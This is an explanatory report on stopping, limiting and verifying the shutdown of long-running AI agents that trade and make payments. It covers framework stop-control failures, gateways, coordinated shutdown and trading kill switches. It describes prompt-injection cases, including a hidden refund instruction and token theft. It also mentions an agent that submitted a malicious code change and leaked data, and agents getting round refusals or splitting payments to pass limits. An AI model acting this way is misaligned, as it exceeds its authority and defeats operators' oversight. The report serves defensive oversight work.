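# Overseeing long-running AI agents that control money and infrastructure: copying, moving and terminating them

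## What is a long-running agent?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Many agents finish one task in a few minutes and stop, but a long-running agent keeps working for weeks or months. It holds credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) to accounts or equipment and keeps notes from past work to reread. Some designs also let it start copies of itself or move between servers. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for what it does.

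An operator needs to be able to stop a long-running agent, limit its copies, move it to other machines, check what it has learned and eventually terminate it permanently. Closing a program is not enough, partly because the agent is more than one program and partly because its orders and payments can still take effect after the software stops.

The example used here and below, including its numbers, is invented. A company has put an agent in charge of its grid battery, a row of container-sized cabinets that can absorb or deliver up to 10 megawatts (MW) and store 20 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough for two hours at full power. The agent has an account on the power market, where it buys electricity when the price is low and sells when the price is high. It pays the firms that maintain the site from a second account. It controls the battery's output by sending a figure in megawatts to an ordinary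 controller on site, which holds the battery to that figure.

### The parts of an agent

A long-running agent is built around a model, a neural network that takes in text and returns text. The model retains nothing between calls. The harness is a software loop that sends the model its instructions and the latest information, reads the action the model returns, runs the matching tool and passes back the result. The harness runs on a host, usually a rented server. An instance is one running copy of the agent, with its own process and working state.

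Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, divide a deployed agent into a lasting part, P = (I, M, B), and a replaceable part, E = (R, H, D). I is the record of the agent's identity, M is its private memory and unfinished work, and B is its "body", meaning its versioned code, prompts, tools and policies. R is the reasoner (the model), H is the harness and D is the host. Chat accounts and other channels are also replaceable. Zhao and Zhao object to the common shorthand that an agent is the model plus the harness, because it describes what produces behaviour at one moment but doesn't explain what makes an agent the same agent a month later.

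Zhao and Zhao tested this on an agent already in use. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back, then replaced OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code, which changed both the model and the harness, and then replaced Slack with Telegram. The identity record, the memory, the code version and 22 old task numbers were all intact afterwards. This is good evidence that the records can survive such changes, though only for one software design. The test doesn't show that the agent behaves the same afterwards, and Zhao and Zhao do not claim that it does. This matters to an operator because swapping the model changes what produces the decisions while leaving the agent's name, notes and bank access in place. For oversight, it seems safer to follow the broader usage of Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) in *Is this machine playing?*, where "agent" means the complete deployed system, including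 the model.

Credentials deserve separate treatment from memory, even though some designs store the two together. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept the harness, the working files and the credentials in a single container, a sealed-off software environment. An attacker who planted instructions in text the model would read (a prompt injection) only had to get the model to look up its own access tokens, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic's engineers moved the tokens into a vault. A go-between program now fetches the right token and makes the outside call, so neither the harness nor the code the model writes handles it. This should also help with control, since an operator can cancel a key in the vault without first finding the process that uses it.

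### Sleeping, waking and resetting

A long-running agent spends most of its time waiting for a reply, a price, an approval or a date. *Long-running agents*, a developer guide from Cloudflare, which hosts web software, describes an agent as something that "exists continuously but runs intermittently". When an event arrives, such as a web request, an email or an alarm the agent set earlier, Cloudflare's platform starts a process, loads the agent's saved data from a database and gives the agent the event to handle. After one or two minutes without activity, the platform unloads the process, and the agent uses no computing power until the next event. This is meant to save money. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 need a process at any moment.

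The platform can also end a process in the middle of work because of a crash, a software update or a resource limit. Saved data, schedules and checkpoints (saved copies of an agent's state from which it can restart) survive, but variables held only in working memory, running timers and unanswered requests are lost. The platform does not automatically replay the interrupted work, so the developer has to decide what the agent should do when it restarts with a job half finished. Anthropic handles crashes in a similar way, by keeping a log of every event outside the harness. When a harness fails, a new one reads the log and continues from the last entry.

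A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job produces more than fits. The software therefore resets the agent from time to time, which means clearing the window and starting a new session. In experiments by Cloos and colleagues, this happened every hour for thirty hours, and the agents carried their experience across each reset in text files.

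After a sleep, a crash or a reset, the model starts with nothing, so the software has to supply the history. Cloudflare lists three methods: replay the whole conversation, save a short summary before going to sleep, or keep a written plan and tell the model which step it has reached. Replaying the conversation grows expensive, and the other two methods leave things out. Anthropic warns that it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need, so it stores the full log. In the battery example, if the notes omit a promise to pay a supplier, the agent loses track of it while the supplier still expects the money.

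An instance's state is everything it needs to carry on where it left off. What happens to state when a process dies depends on the kind of state.

| Kind of state | Example from the battery agent (invented) | When the process dies |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | An order has gone to the market; no confirmation has come back | Survives only if the agent saved it in time |
| Memory | A note that cabinet 7 runs hot on summer afternoons and that a ceiling of 8 MW kept it cool | Survives in files or a database |
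| Settings | Payments above €5,000 need a person's approval | Survive |
| Credentials | The key to the trading account; the token for the payment account | Stay valid until they expire or someone cancels them |
| Scheduled jobs | An alarm at 01:55 to begin charging; a supplier payment on Friday | Survive, and can start the agent again |
| Obligations in the world | 18 MWh sold for delivery between 18:00 and 20:00 | Unaffected: the market's own books hold them |

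Obligations are the awkward case because a checkpoint can contain a record of an open order but not the order itself. Restoring yesterday's checkpoint brings back the agent's notes from yesterday but does not undo a sale it made today.

### One day with the battery agent

At 01:55 an alarm wakes the agent. The battery holds 1 MWh. Power is cheap, so the agent buys 18 MWh at €40 per MWh, sends the site controller a schedule to charge at 9 MW for two hours, and goes back to sleep. The battery charges while no agent process exists. At 09:10 the agent wakes again when the cooling contractor emails an invoice for €4,200. It checks the invoice against its record of the visit and schedules payment for Friday. The amount is under the €5,000 limit, so nobody has to approve the payment. At 11:30 the agent submits its offers for the following day.

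At 14:05 the site controller reports a high temperature in cabinet 7. The agent searches its notes, finds the entry from June and lowers the battery's ceiling to 8 MW. The day before, it had sold 18 MWh at €130 per MWh for delivery between 18:00 and 20:00, but at 8 MW the battery can deliver only 16 MWh in that time. The agent could raise the ceiling again and risk the equipment, deliver too little and pay the market's penalty, or buy the missing 2 MWh from someone else. It compares the costs and buys the 2 MWh at €150 per MWh.

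Seconds after the agent sends the order, the hosting company restarts the server for an update, and the market's reply is lost. A new process starts, reads the log and finds an order with no confirmation. It checks the order's status with the market, sees that the purchase went through and does not order again. If the developer had written the recovery step as "send it again", the agent would have bought the electricity twice, for a total of 4 MWh.

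The evening delivery passes without trouble. At 20:05 the agent adds a line about the temperature to its notes, sets its next alarm and stops running. The day's trading brought in €2,340 and cost €1,020, leaving €1,320 before losses and fees. Six processes ran for perhaps fifty minutes in total, and no person approved anything.

### How far such agents are in use

Many surveys measure AI "use", but they count a firm that uses an agent to draft reports as a user, so they are little help in estimating how many systems run as the battery agent does. The relevant criteria here are whether the software acts without a person approving each step and how much it decides for itself.

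Public evidence suggests that financial firms have so far been cautious with autonomous AI. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use it for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. Her source is *AI in Trading* (2026), a February review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body. It reports that AI in trading works inside larger systems under human supervision, with limits on price and order size that are applied outside the AI. Generative AI, which includes the language models behind today's agents, is "not currently understood" to trade directly. Because Breeden relies on the FMSB review, the two count as one piece of evidence. That evidence is weak because it is eight months old and rests on conversations with member firms, which have an interest in describing their controls as sound.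 Breeden herself thought the picture could change quickly, and raised the possibility of market-wide halts in case faulty models cause a crash. On payments, she found that consumers and merchants mainly use agents for recommendations and people carry out the transaction. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate that final step.

*AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, collected 836 uses of AI from firms and classed 17% of them as agentic, mostly for internal purposes. Ten uses were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. The figures measure adoption and don't show how much supervision each system gets.

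Battery trading has gone further, though with simpler software. According to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026), automated bidding now accounts for the vast majority of the revised bids that batteries and renewable plants submit to Australia's main electricity market. The regulator defines automated bidding as an algorithm that follows pre-set instructions with little or no human intervention, and it holds the market participant responsible for whatever the algorithm sends. Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) describes more human involvement, in which a trader often changes a setting and the algorithm then produces and submits the bids. Fluence had reason to stress the trader's part, since it supplies such software and was arguing against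 a duty to disclose its use. Both documents describe software that submits bids without a person approving each one, but neither describes software that works out its own strategy.

SigenAgent, which the equipment maker Sigenergy launched in May 2026, may be the closest commercial product to the battery agent. Solarserver's *KI-Agent von Sigenergy konfiguriert Photovoltaik-Anlagen und Batteriespeicher* (2026) relays the company's claims that it runs solar panels and batteries to meet goals the user sets, and trades stored power on fast-moving markets. Sigenergy also says the agent needs the user's explicit consent to change critical parameters. No independent account of its performance has turned up.

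On the grid itself, agents have an advisory role. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro describes a set of agents that California's grid operator uses daily. Each night, they need less than eight minutes to go through more than 500 requests to take power plants out of service, and human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at the company that built the system, so the speed is a vendor's figure, but a vendor has little reason to understate its product's autonomy.

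The best evidence of software running physical equipment by itself comes from a Japanese chemical plant. Engineers trained a controller by trial and error on a simulator of the plant, checked its behaviour against plant data and then moved in phases to autonomous operation, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The supplier's own account, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that the controller is still in routine use. However, its task is narrow. It balances liquid levels, heat recovery and product quality in a section of one plant, and it makes no payments to suppliers. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) reports that process plants still depend heavily on human operators for faults that fall outside the pre-set logic. It proposes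 using language-model agents to plan responses to these faults, with a separate checker that tests every proposal before it reaches the equipment.

All the components of the battery agent exist: hosting for agents that run for months, battery systems that bid without approval, and a learned controller on a live plant. There is no public evidence that anyone has combined them into one unsupervised agent that controls both money and equipment.

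### What sets these agents apart from ordinary software

One difference between an agent and a rule-based bidding program is that the agent chooses its own steps. Both can run for years and hold passwords, so those traits don't distinguish an agent. The battery agent bought back 2 MWh after a temperature alarm, though it had no rule to do so, and a person who had read all its code and settings that morning could not have predicted the purchase.

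Agents also change through experience, even when nobody alters the model. Cloos and colleagues placed thirteen copies of one agent, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, on the same simulated island with no assigned goal. After thirty hours, each copy had a different history and different notes. Twelve had written down a way to combine a jump with a forward move. The thirteenth had not, and it never got onto a raised platform. When the experimenters deleted the entries on one technique from an agent's notes, the agent did worse on the task that needed that technique. Deleting a false belief improved performance. An island of blocks is very different from a power market, and thirty hours is a short time, but the experiment shows that the learning was stored in plain text files the agent wrote for itself. The battery agent's note about cabinet 7 is the same kind of file.

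Finally, the effects of an agent's actions persist. The bidding program can also leave open orders behind when it crashes, but the operator can tell from its rules what kinds of commitment might be outstanding. An agent that chooses its own steps may have agreed to something nobody foresaw, and the operator has to search for it in the agent's records and in those of the market, the bank and the suppliers.

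## Why can an agent's actions continue after it has been stopped?

Killing an agent's process prevents that process from issuing new instructions, but it does not cancel those already sent to other systems, such as a market, a bank, a job scheduler or a second agent. Those systems usually carry out the instructions without checking whether the sender is still running, and some will restart the agent.

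### What survives a stop

A pending action is an instruction that an agent has sent or scheduled but that has not yet taken effect. For instance, the bank will pay the battery agent's supplier on Friday whether or not the agent is running. A pending action can also take effect within seconds. A harness often runs a slow tool call in a separate thread, which runs alongside the main program, and cancelling the main task does not necessarily stop the thread.

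An action that failed before the stop can still succeed afterward if software retries it automatically. Business software commonly resends a request that gets no answer. If a message queue outside the agent does the resending, it can continue after the agent's own process has stopped. For example, an operator who checks the market one minute after stopping a trading agent may find no order, even though the queue will try again in ten minutes.

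Scheduled jobs also survive a stop. If an operator tries to stop the battery agent at noon, there may be no running process to kill, and the scheduled job will start the agent at 01:55 as usual.

Programs the agent has launched and work it has delegated to other agents also continue, because they run in separate processes. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), a design paper from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, adds that saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings may affect other agents after the original run has ended. Stopping the agent can also trigger new activity. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Engineers use such signals to restart crashed services, but a missing signal doesn't show whether the agent crashed or was stopped deliberately.

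Finally, the agent's credentials still work after a stop. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) includes every credential an agent can use when considering the damage it could do. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* lists API keys (passwords for software), OAuth grants (permission to act on a user's behalf in another service), SSH keys (which open remote sessions on servers) and sessions already logged in. Any surviving copy or program that holds one of these can keep using it.

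### Do the stop controls in agent frameworks work?

Many developers build agents on a framework, a library that supplies most of the harness. Frameworks usually include controls for stopping: an approval gate that pauses the agent until a person decides, a cancel command and a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls block actions in six open-source frameworks. Khan, an independent researcher, held them to four conditions:

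- While the agent waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes place.
- A rejected action never takes place.
- Resuming after a pause does not repeat an action.
- Once the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout, no further action takes effect.

Khan derives the conditions from the names of the controls, their documentation and published advice to developers. The frameworks do not formally promise to meet all of them, and Khan calls the failures a mismatch between what operators are led to expect and what they get.

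Each test, or probe, is a very small program with no AI model in it. Ordinary functions stand in for the agent's steps, and a tool that would send an email or a payment adds a line to a log instead. Khan defined each failure before running the probe, then checked when and how many times the line appeared. Without a model there is no randomness, so a failure has to come from the framework. Every verdict was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

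| Framework | Action runs during an approval pause | Finished action repeats on resuming | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
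| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before the action | Not tested | Yes | No, but the action takes effect before the late timeout report |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The approval gate failed in all five frameworks that have one. When an agent starts several actions in the same step, the framework pauses only the branch that contains the approval request. An action on a parallel branch finishes while the person is still deciding, so a rejection comes too late. Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions escape the pause. All 577 actions scheduled in parallel with the approval request and in the same step ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 that came after the request on the same path. This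 suggests that putting the approval request directly before each action that needs it would be a partial remedy, and it would require no new software.

Whether cancellation works depends on details an operator is unlikely to know. Python can interrupt a tool written in asynchronous code, which hands back control while it waits, but not the same tool running on a separate thread. In LangGraph.js, even the asynchronous version kept running. The frameworks differ more on timeouts. LangGraph and the Microsoft framework have no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one from outside, and the action still took effect after that limit expired. The OpenAI framework doesn't allow its time limit to be set on a tool it can't interrupt, which seems the least misleading of these designs.

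Switching to more robust software solves only part of the problem. Temporal, a system for running long jobs, records each finished step so that a restarted job does not repeat it. This prevented repeats in Khan's tests, but parallel actions still ran during a pause, and timed-out work still took effect. Cancellation worked only for tools that reported back regularly while running. These cancellation and timeout results match Temporal's documentation.

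Khan then tested four real models in LangGraph, running each one 300 times across three tasks chosen because they tended to trigger the fault. An action went through during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. This happened every time a model requested the risky combination of actions.

Khan chose the tasks and placed the approval request and the action on parallel branches, so the figure of 215 does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. On an existing set of simulated customer-service tasks, none of the 71 batches that contained a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup, the combination that triggers the fault in the main experiment. GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches. When Khan gave it tasks that called for two separate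 consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Attackers can also provoke the fault. In 400 runs with a support ticket containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund, models requested the risky combination 121 times, and the refund went through every time.

The models are not the newest, but the fault lies in the frameworks, so a better model would change how often it occurs but would not remove it. There is less evidence from real use. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, mostly repeated actions and problems with overlapping approval requests, but none of an action that went through while a person was deciding. An operator might never notice such a case, though that is a guess. The paper is a preprint by one author who also built the proposed fix, so independent replication would be valuable.

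### A gateway outside the agent

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate gateway program that every consequential action must pass through. Before a tool acts, it sends the gateway a request with a run identifier and a key that names the action, such as a refund for a particular order. The gateway checks, in order, whether someone has cancelled the run, whether it has already released the same action, and whether a person has rejected the action. It refuses the request if any of these is true. If the action needs approval, the gateway holds it until a decision arrives; otherwise it releases the action. The tool makes the outside call only after the release. The framework can still run steps at the wrong moment, but the gateway refuses late or repeated steps.

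When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gateway in place, no action got through during a pause, and none did in the 400 runs with the hidden refund instruction. The gateway also blocked the cancellation, timeout and repetition failures in every framework that had shown them. In a small test of normal work, it released all 20 legitimate actions and added about a millisecond to each. If the gateway fails, the tools must refuse to act, so an outage stops the agent's work but lets nothing through.

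The protection depends on every tool using the gateway. If a developer forgets to connect one, the agent can use it to bypass the gateway, and finding all the tools in a large system may be the hardest part of the job. Khan showed that Linux can prevent this for network traffic by allowing the agent's tools to connect only to the gateway, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error. Developers also have to mark which actions need approval, because the gateway releases unmarked actions immediately, even during a pause. The gateway cannot recall an action after releasing it.

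Another limit is that SoundGate's cancel command applies to only one run, which matters especially for agents that sleep and wake. If an alarm starts a new run with a new identifier the next day, the cancellation does not cover it. To stop a long-running agent, an operator would need to block the agent's whole identity, which would be a small addition to Khan's design.

### Coordinated shutdown

A gateway controls new actions but does not find the work an agent has already started. Lu proposes a procedure called coordinated shutdown to do this. Lu wrote it for testing AI systems before release and reports no trial of it, but the problem is much the same for an agent in use.

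The procedure depends on records that the surrounding system keeps while the agent works. These list every task the agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions each task uses. The agent must not be able to change these records or the shutdown controls. When someone orders a stop, a shutdown controller uses the records to cancel running and waiting tasks, switch off schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and settings that could restart the work. If other agents have already acted on those instructions, the controller may have to stop their work too.

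Before stopping the agent, the controller must disable any program that would react to the loss of the agent's signal, or at least disable that reaction. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement must also take over first. For example, the company that owns the battery might need a person or a simple rule-based program ready to handle the evening's delivery.

After a shutdown, a verifier separate from the software that carried it out looks for running processes, waiting tasks and remaining access. Checking is easier than running the agent, because detecting a process doesn't require understanding a trading strategy. But the verifier confirms only what it checks, and Lu says it should not delay an urgent stop. If the records have gaps and the controller cannot tell which tasks belong to the agent, it may have to stop unrelated work as well.

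Lu acknowledges that shutdown stops only activity the controller still controls. If an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information outside, stopping it may not undo the effect. On 28 July 2026, for example, monitoring at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub. They stopped all related tests and disabled internal access, but the proposed change was already on a public site. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes what appears to be the same case and reports that the attack failed, with no evidence of harm.

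### Cutting the network and the link to the model

*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will later replace. The advice says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. It warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and that operators should also be able to restrict network access quickly and interrupt communication between the agent and the model.

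Cutting off an agent's access to its model stops the harness from getting new decisions, but a program the agent launched earlier can keep running because it may not need the model. Cutting the network stops that program from reaching a bank or market, provided the cut covers the machine it runs on. Neither measure affects a payment the bank has already accepted.

Suddenly cutting an agent's network connection has drawbacks. If an order is on its way to the market, the agent may be unable to tell the operator whether it arrived. A program that waits for the agent's signal will react as if the agent had been killed. If the agent controls equipment, the equipment also needs a safe state to fall back on. Still, when an agent is doing harm and there is no gateway to close, cutting the network and the model link at once is probably the best choice.

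### A general stopping order

Khan's results and Lu's procedure together suggest the order below. It depends on preparation, in particular a gateway, a list of the agent's tasks and operator logins that the agent doesn't hold. There seems to be no published test of the whole sequence.

1. Block new actions at the gateway. One command covers every instance, thread and launched program that has to pass through it, including those the operator doesn't know about. The operator should cut the link to the model at the same time, because an agent that meets refusals may look for another route.
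2. Revoke access. A program with its own copy of a key could bypass the gateway, but the market and the bank will reject a cancelled key. Revocation can take longer because each service has its own procedure, so the gateway needs to be closed first. Logged-in sessions need separate attention, since they can outlast the password that opened them.
3. Cancel pending work. Revoking a key does not withdraw instructions that another system has already accepted. The operator now uses the separate logins to withdraw payments, clear retry queues, delete alarms, stop delegated tasks and disable anything that would restart the agent. Doing this earlier would allow the agent to create new tasks while the operator was cancelling old ones.
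4. Halt the instances. By this point the operator has disabled the known triggers, and any copy that does start has no working keys. Waiting until now also gives the operator a chance to save the agent's working state for investigators.
5. Verify. Someone other than the person who ran the shutdown should look for processes, tasks and logins that still work, and look again after the next scheduled job would have run.

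Suppose an engineer first kills the battery agent's process, at 15:00 on a Wednesday (the details are again invented). The agent has just sent an order for 2 MWh. It has a €4,200 payment scheduled for Friday and an alarm set for 01:55. It has also launched a program that starts a new copy of the agent on a second server after ten minutes without a signal.

The engineer kills the process. The hosting service treats this as a crash and starts a replacement, so she kills that too and switches off automatic restarts. Ten minutes later, a copy with working keys and the old task list starts on the second server and resumes trading. Even if she finds and ends that copy, the alarm starts the agent again at 01:55 and it buys 18 MWh at €40 per MWh, for €720, and the bank still pays the €4,200 on Friday.

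If she closes the gateway first, later instructions from any copy fail. She then cancels the keys, withdraws Friday's payment through the company's own bank login, deletes the alarm and removes the program on the second server before ending the process. A colleague checks both servers that afternoon and again at 02:00, and finds nothing running. The purchase of 2 MWh still stands because the market accepted it before she began, and the company must deliver any power the agent had sold for that evening.

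## Which kill switches work for agents that trade and make payments?

The most dependable controls block a bad order or payment before it is sent, and are run by someone other than the agent. Controls that act later do less, because a cancel command only withdraws orders that nobody has accepted yet, and a market-wide halt stops all trading but leaves each firm with whatever it has already bought or sold. Regulators designed most of these controls before today's AI agents existed, for trading programs that follow fixed rules. The table lists the controls from closest to the agent to furthest away.

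| Control | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the agent's own software | A bad order or payment that the agent proposes | Faults in that same software; programs that use the agent's keys directly |
| Spending cap at the bank or wallet | Payments above the cap, from any program that uses the account | Bad payments under the cap |
| Broker's pre-trade check | Orders over a limit on price, size or total exposure | Bad orders within the limits; orders sent through another broker |
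| Cancel-all command | Orders still waiting in the market | Completed trades; new orders, unless access is also closed |
| Exchange kill switch | Waiting orders that the firm cannot reach itself | Completed trades; orders on other exchanges |
| Cancellation on disconnect | Waiting orders, once the connection drops | Completed trades; orders sent over another connection |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | All trading on that market for a time | Existing positions, deliveries already due, payments |

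### Limits in the agent and at its accounts

An operator can write a limit into the agent's instructions, such as never spending more than €5,000 without approval, but the model may misread it or follow an attacker's text instead. A check in the harness is stronger because ordinary code compares the amount with the limit and produces the same result every time. But it covers only the actions that pass through it, and an agent with permission to edit its own tools may be able to edit the check too.

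ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance for regulators and trading firms, separates hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops an order, and traders cannot override it on their own authority. Changing the limit requires a review involving risk and compliance staff. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can still place the order. With an AI agent, the warning needs to reach a person, because an agent that confirms its own order adds no check. ESMA also recommends building hard limits into the trading algorithm where possible. That is reasonable for a program with fixed rules, but an agent that can change its tools also needs a hard limit in a system it cannot access.

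ESMA warns that traders must not be able to get round a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones. If the payment tool blocks a €6,000 invoice, an agent could make two payments of €3,000 simply to finish the job, without any intent to deceive. A limit on each payment therefore needs a limit on the total as well. In the battery example, payments above €5,000 need a person's approval, but nothing described so far would stop the agent from paying ten invoices of €4,200 in one afternoon, a total of €42,000.

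It is better to have the bank enforce the limit on total spending. A daily cap on the agent's account applies to every program that uses the account, including copies the operator has lost track of, and it works even when the agent's own records are wrong. The company can keep the agent's account separate from the one it uses for wages and taxes, and top it up weekly. The balance then acts as a cap, provided the account has no overdraft.

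### Checks at the broker

A broker can check each client order before passing it to an exchange, and US law requires such checks in securities trading. The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), requires brokers and dealers with access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to reject any order that would take a client, or the firm itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders outside set limits on price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a client cannot loosen them.

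*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) imposes similar duties on investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 15 requires price collars, which block orders too far from a set price, and limits on order value, order volume and the number of messages. It also requires a throttle that shuts the system off after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. When clients trade through a firm's own connection to the exchange, Article 20 requires the firm to run its own checks on their orders, separate from any the clients run, and allows only the firm to change the limits.

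This separation helps with oversight because an attacker who takes over the agent still cannot raise the broker's limit, and the broker does not need to understand why the agent placed an order. But a size limit does not stop a bad trade of ordinary size. A broker that allows the battery agent to sell up to 20 MWh would let through a sale of 8 MWh on an evening when the battery is out of service.

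Both sets of rules concern financial markets, so they would not normally govern the battery company's sales of electricity for physical delivery. The EU has a separate law for wholesale energy, REMIT. Better Regulation's *Article 5a Algorithmic trading* (2024) reproduces its requirement that anyone trading energy by algorithm have suitable trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. These duties have applied since May 2024, according to *Market surveillance newsletter December 2024* (2024) from Nord Pool, a European power exchange. Bird & Bird's *Are you ready for REMIT II* links them to the danger of mistaken orders, such as one in Finland in November 2023. It notes that every such case up to then appeared to involve a human trader, so there was little direct evidence of algorithms making these mistakes when the rules took effect.

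A limit required by law may still be missing or badly set. ESMA and national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls in 2024 and found that most firms had them, but that their set-up and governance were "not always robust". An operator could ask its broker for the exact limits on the agent's account, then send a harmless order that those limits should block, in a test system if the broker has one.

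### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router led to a loss of more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled. No AI was involved, but the router acted on its own, had direct access to the markets and kept trading while Knight tried to work out what was wrong.

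The router, SMARS, took each customer order (the parent order) and sent smaller child orders to exchanges to fill it. It also contained Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares, which Power Peg needed in order to stop, and did not retest the remaining code.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, or setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check, and nobody did. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody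 acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The seven updated servers then worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer counted the shares it had traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes.

Knight's engineers searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, so further customer orders triggered it there too. By the time the router stopped sending orders, Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion in 74 others.

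The attempted repair is the part most relevant to AI agents. Knight's engineers did damage by removing the newest code while the system could still trade. Their guess about the cause was sensible, because the system had failed on the day of an update. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The general stopping order given earlier puts blocking first so that an operator can be wrong about the cause without making new trades.

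The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the first case brought under the market access rule. The rule had been in force for about a year when the router failed, and Knight had concluded from its own reviews that it complied.

### What a hard limit would have changed at Knight

Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unexplained shares collected. The limit might have helped, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Its main risk screen showed positions without their limits, relied on a person to notice a problem and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the account mixed shares from several sources and they could not quickly tell where the new shares had come from.

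By a rough calculation, an automatic $2 million position limit could have prevented almost all of Knight's loss. Knight's net long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion after 45 minutes. If they grew evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million per second and would have passed the limit in under a second. The final loss was about 7% of the positions. At the same rate, a $2 million position would have lost about $140,000.

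A limit that tight might also have interrupted Knight's normal business. A looser limit of $100 million would have taken effect after about 40 seconds and, on the same assumptions, kept the loss to about $7 million. These figures show only the rough size of the saving, because positions probably did not grow evenly.

The type of limit also matters. The trades averaged just under 100 shares each, so a maximum order size would probably have blocked very few orders. Knight had a price limit, but it allowed orders up to 9.5% away from the market price and did not apply to the 212 customer orders, because these had arrived before the market opened. A limit on the total position would have worked, and so would comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it. A throttle like the one now in EU law might also have worked.

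The location of the check also matters. Knight checked orders before they reached the router, and the 212 customer orders it checked were valid. The fault occurred after those checks. An agent's limit should therefore be applied after the last piece of software that can create, split or repeat an order. Orders should count toward the limit as soon as they leave, as Article 15 of the European Commission's regulation requires, not when completed trades appear in the accounts.

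Such a limit has to act automatically. Article 16 of the regulation requires alerts to reach staff within five seconds of unusual trading. At Knight's average pace, positions would have grown by about $12 million before the alert appeared, and by about another $150 million if someone then took a minute to read it and decide what to do.

### What a cancel command does

Article 12 of the EU regulation requires investment firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use in an emergency. Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer to a question about the rule, describes the duty in the same terms.

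CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a page in a trading platform where a user can cancel working orders by account, customer, trader, contract or algorithm, among other groupings. The user can narrow the request, for instance to buy orders or the current day's orders, and has to confirm it. For an agent, cancelling by account is probably safer than cancelling by algorithm, because an order sent through a tool the agent wrote itself may lack the right algorithm label but still has to come from one of the company's accounts.

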